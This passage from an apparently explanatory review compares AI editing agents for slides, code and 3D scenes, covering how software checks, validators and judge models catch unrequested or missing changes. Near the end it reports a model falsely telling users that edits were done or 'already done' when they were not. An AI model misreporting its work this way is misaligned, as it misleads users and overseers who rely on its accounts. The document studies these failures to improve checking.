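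After an edit, software can compare the original file with the edited one and list every difference. If it also has a record of the permitted changes, it can flag all the others without interpreting the request. This check doesn't catch requested changes that the model omitted, because they produce no difference between the files.

| Failure | Can software find it by comparing the files? |
|---|---|
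| Class names rewritten | Yes, if it has a list of permitted changes |
| Whole Coffee card deleted | Yes, if it has a list of permitted changes |
| File returned unchanged | Yes |
| Tea price deleted instead of Coffee price | Only if the recorded target is correct |
| Cocoa card not moved | No, the checker must know that the user asked for it |
| Butterfly wing moved the wrong way | No, the checker must know the intended direction |

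Strict limits can also do harm. If the software records the wrong target, it blocks the correct edit and approves the wrong one. If it protects a chart's legend, a model that recolours the bars can't update the legend to match.

### Choosing the shapes before editing a slide

Kim, Jung and Choo (2026), in *EditPPT*, apply both remedies to PowerPoint. Their system divides each request among several agents that run on the same model:

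1. Software reads the deck through PowerPoint's programming interface and lists each slide's shapes, with their text, positions and formatting.
2. A planner reads an outline of the whole deck and chooses the slides to change.
3. A dispatcher chooses the exact shapes and passes them to one of five specialists, for text, tables, charts, layout or whole slides.
4. The specialist edits the shapes with the tools for its own subject. The system has 37 tools, and none of them runs code written by a model.
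5. After each tool call, software checks the other shapes on the slide. It puts back any that moved, and rejects the call if one disappeared or its text changed.
6. A validator reads the request and the list of changed shapes, and names any missing or wrong changes.

If some changes are missing but none are wrong, the specialist continues from where it stopped. If any change is wrong, software restores the slide and the specialist starts again. After three failed attempts, the software keeps whichever attempt has the fewest missing changes and no wrong ones. If every attempt has a wrong change, it restores the original slide.

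The team tested the system on 183 tasks in 28 real decks. For each slide a task affects, they marked which shapes must change, which may change and which must not. The "may change" group allows for ambiguity in the request, such as whether "body text" includes footnotes. Fixed rules score 157 of the tasks, and a judge model helps with the other 26.

A task succeeds only if every target slide is correct and nothing else in the deck has changed without permission. Preservation is defined more narrowly here than elsewhere, as the share of correctly targeted slides on which the system made no unrequested change to other shapes.

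| System | Model | Tasks completed | Target slides correct | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditPPT | GPT-6-sol | 74.9% | 89.0% | 98.1% |
| EditPPT | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.3% | 88.8% | 97.6% |
| EditPPT | GPT-6-luna | 73.8% | 88.5% | 98.9% |
| EditPPT | Qwen3.8-27B | 72.1% | 87.4% | 97.4% |
| EditPPT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% | 83.8% | 98.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.8% | 81.5% | 93.9% |
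| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.6% | 54.4% | 84.7% |
| PPTPilot | GPT-6-sol | 51.4% | 69.1% | 98.3% |
| PPTPilot | Qwen3.8-27B | 50.3% | 47.3% | 93.1% |
| PPTPilot | GPT-6-luna | 43.2% | 59.0% | 96.3% |
| Talk to Your Slides | GPT-6-sol | 35.5% | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Talk to Your Slides | GPT-6-luna | 29.0% | 41.3% | 95.5% |

With Claude Sonnet 5, EditPPT and Claude Code completed almost the same number of tasks, but Claude Code made unrequested changes on 6.1% of the slides it had correctly targeted, compared with 2.4% for EditPPT. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the gap was much wider, at 15.3% for Claude Code and 2.0% for EditPPT. EditPPT's task completion rate was also 13 percentage points higher with Haiku, but that gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

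When the team counted all optional changes as damage, the lead in preservation over Claude Code with Sonnet 5 shrank and was no longer statistically clear for most of the models.

An agent can also achieve high preservation by doing very little. PPTPilot, the agent that edits through either Python or XML, preserved 98.3% of its correctly targeted slides with GPT-6-sol, but it returned no changed deck for 36 of the 183 tasks.

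Talk to Your Slides had trouble finding the content it was supposed to edit. Its planner receives only the file name and the number of slides, so it often plans an edit for every slide. The system also can't read the text inside grouped shapes. With GPT-6-sol, it left 180 of the 186 grouped target shapes unchanged, while EditPPT changed 179 with the same model.

EditPPT's extra steps add time and cost. With Sonnet 5, it took an average of 4.9 minutes and $0.92 per task, compared with 1.6 minutes and $0.39 for Claude Code.

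### Which of the limits helped

Kim and colleagues used GPT-6-luna to test versions of the system with parts removed, to see how much each part contributed. One version replaced the dispatcher and the specialists with a single agent that had all 37 tools. Another left out the check on the finished edit.

| Version | Tasks completed | Preservation | Wrong slides, as a share of slides edited |
|---|---|---|---|
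| Full system | 73.8% | 98.9% | 0.5% |
| Single agent | 61.7% | 98.7% | 5.6% |
| No validation | 70.5% | 96.8% | 0.5% |

The single agent changed 98 slides it should have left alone, compared with 9 for the full system. Most of these errors came from requests with a condition, such as changing only the slides that mention a certain term. Choosing the shapes in a separate step, or giving each specialist fewer tools, therefore helped more than checking the result. The experiment removed the separate step and the tool limits together, so it can't show which mattered more.

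It also doesn't show whether fixed tools are better than code written by the model, because the full system and the single agent used the same tools. The comparison with Claude Code doesn't settle this either, since the two systems differ in many other ways.

Validation led to a retry in 57 tasks. Nine of these succeeded only with validation and three only without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Damage fell more clearly, with preservation on these tasks rising from 93.0% to 97.7%.

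The validator accepted 1,525 slides on the first attempt, and 127 of them were wrong. In 111 of those, the requested change was incomplete or had failed. In the other 16, the edit damaged other shapes or changed the wrong slide. This pattern is what one would expect from a check that compares files, but the earlier safeguards had also probably prevented much of the damage, leaving less for the validator to miss.

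### When the limits get in the way

An agent that sees only one slide can't follow a rule that depends on other slides. One task was to add a transition to each of 30 slides without using the same one on neighbouring slides. With GPT-6-sol, each specialist chose an effect without knowing what the others had chosen, and 29 slides in a row got the checkerboard effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, the planner assigned alternating effects in advance and the task succeeded.

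A model may fail to fix an error even when the validator identifies it correctly. Another request was for a new table column with the heading "Status". GPT-6-sol added the column but left the heading empty. The validator detected this and named the tool that would fill it in, but after each restoration the specialist only added the column again, so the final deck had a column with no heading.

### Checking code with tests

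For code, tests can check whether an edit works. *SAFEdit* splits each edit among three agents, all running GPT-4.1. The planner specifies the target, the required changes and what must stay the same, but writes no code. The editor applies the plan literally, and the verifier runs the tests. If any fail, fixed rules turn the error log into a short message with the expected result, the actual result and a suggested repair. The editor can then try again, up to a limit of three rounds.

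SAFEdit solved 68.6% of 445 EDIT-Bench problems with the relevant code highlighted. A single agent with the same model, tests and limit on attempts solved 60.0%. SAFEdit's first attempts passed 51.2% of the time, and revisions after failed tests added the other 17.4 percentage points. The study includes no test of SAFEdit without the planner or without the rewritten error messages, so it is unclear why SAFEdit outperformed the single agent.

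The study also claims a lead over Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 64.8% on the full benchmark. But Claude Sonnet 4 had one attempt and no test results, while SAFEdit could revise its edits using the same tests used to score it. Programmers usually don't yet have tests for a new change they request.

To find out what still went wrong, GPT-4.1 sorted the failures into four categories:

- **Instruction hallucination:** the model ignores or misreads the request, for example by deleting a function instead of adding a log message.
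- **Implementation gap:** it attempts the right change but writes incorrect code.
- **Regression error:** it breaks something that worked before.
- **Context misalignment:** this is the study's term for incomplete propagation.

SAFEdit had no regression errors, while the single agent had some in four of the five languages in which the requests were written. Most of the remaining failures in both systems were instruction hallucinations or implementation gaps. The paper's abstract reports fewer instruction hallucinations with SAFEdit, but its detailed results don't clearly support this. In those results, the single agent's failures were mostly implementation gaps, while SAFEdit's were more evenly divided between the two categories.

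The absence of regression errors is also only limited evidence that SAFEdit left working code intact. The labels cover only edits that failed a test, and EDIT-Bench's tests typically run less than half of the file, so SAFEdit could have broken other code without failing a test.

SAFEdit needs at least three model calls for each edit, and five or six if it has to revise.

### Using criticism as the next instruction

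Tests can't measure whether a slide looks the way the user wanted, so *ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model instead. After each attempt, GPT-5.5 reads the request and a list of the changes, sometimes with pictures. It scores the edit from 0 to 5 and explains what is wrong, and that explanation becomes the editing model's next instruction. The process stops when the score reaches 4 or after three rounds.

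With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the editor, the judge accepted 35 of 53 edits immediately. Of the 18 that went through revision, 13 improved, 2 stayed the same and 3 got worse. The average score rose from 4.04 to 4.45. Reverting to the earlier version whenever the score fell removed all three declines.

ACE also scored higher than Claude Code with the same model, 4.23 to 3.81 over 94 tasks, and cost about 44% less on the 53-task set. However, Claude Code edited an HTML version of each deck, so the two systems used different formats and tools.

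GPT-5.5 both guided the revisions and scored them, which is an obvious weakness. It measured an average gain of 0.94 points, while two other judge models measured 0.61 and 0.56. Up to about a third of the gain may reflect GPT-5.5's preferences. The rest seems to be real, since people who didn't know which version was which chose the revised one in 81% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

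### Can vision models check an edit?

In tests by Reux and colleagues, Llama 3.2 Vision and GPT-4o mini were better at recognising failed edits than correct drawings. Llama 3.2 Vision rejected 51 of the 100 correct drawings and accepted 48 of the 232 failed edits. GPT-4o mini rejected 28 correct drawings and accepted 20 failed edits.

A checker like this becomes less useful as the editing model improves. Suppose GPT-4o mini's error rates stay the same whatever it checks. If 28% of edits are correct, about 11% of its rejections are mistakes. If 75% are correct, almost half of its rejections are mistakes, and if 90% are correct, nearly three-quarters are. Each mistaken rejection leads to another attempt, in which the model may spoil a good edit.

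Newer checkers are better. In 2026, Reux and colleagues reported an F1 score of up to 0.815 for models that judged whether an edit to a drawing had followed the instruction. Checkers still need to see the result. In one example from *3DCodeEdit*, the edited program defined the stepped side rails the user had asked for, but the finished object lacked them.

Slides have the same problem, because a list of shapes doesn't show whether text overflows its box. Kim and colleagues inspected 3,149 slides whose appearance had changed during two EditPPT runs and found new visual defects on 116 (3.7%). On one slide with a dark background, changing the font had also turned the white text black.

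GPT-6-luna noticed 69 of 88 such defects. Two people who checked the same slides noticed 50 and 66, and they wrongly flagged only one and two of 30 clean slides. Repairing the defects was harder. The team trained a small model to do this and examined 40 hand-picked results. The model removed 20 of 37 defects and reduced six more, but it also flagged three clean slides and damaged two of them.

*Pixels or Code?* (2026), a benchmark of edits to visual files, used a model and then human reviewers to check its reference edits. Both checked each edit for the requested change, the updates that depend on it and the content that should stay the same.

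### Edits that the model only says it made

A model's own account of its work isn't a reliable check. In *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap*, Chen and Kristensson (2026) asked 24 people to edit virtual-reality scenes by speaking to a system running on GPT-5.2. For each request, the model returned a message to the user and, if needed, a structured list of edited objects, which software applied to the scene.

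The researchers found errors in 437 of 1,612 exchanges. In 28 exchanges, the model did nothing and wrongly stated that it had already done what the user asked. This typically happened after it had put buildings outside the permitted area. When the user asked it to move them inside, it treated them as already there. In another nine exchanges, the system reported that an edit, a deletion or an undo had succeeded when it had failed or was incomplete. It told one participant that a chair was gone when the chair was still in the room.

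These false reports made up only about 2% of the exchanges, but users can't be relied on to notice errors. In the city scene, where errors were most common, participants reported a median of four errors but encountered a median of 10.5. Eleven of the 24 also said the system had failed to create an object there, although it never did. Some of the objects it created were outside their view.

Chen and Kristensson recommend that software check the state of the scene before each new request instead of trusting the model's earlier messages. Comparing the files before and after an edit would reveal a deletion that the model reported but didn't make. To detect a false "already done" message, the software also needs a description of what the finished edit should look like.

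EditPPT had a similar gap in its checks. One task was to turn the section-number badges gold on 18 slides. With GPT-6-sol, the dispatcher chose the right badge on every slide, but the specialist recoloured only 14 and issued no command for the other four. The software treated those four as already gold and skipped validation. Checking the colour of each badge would have caught all four omissions.
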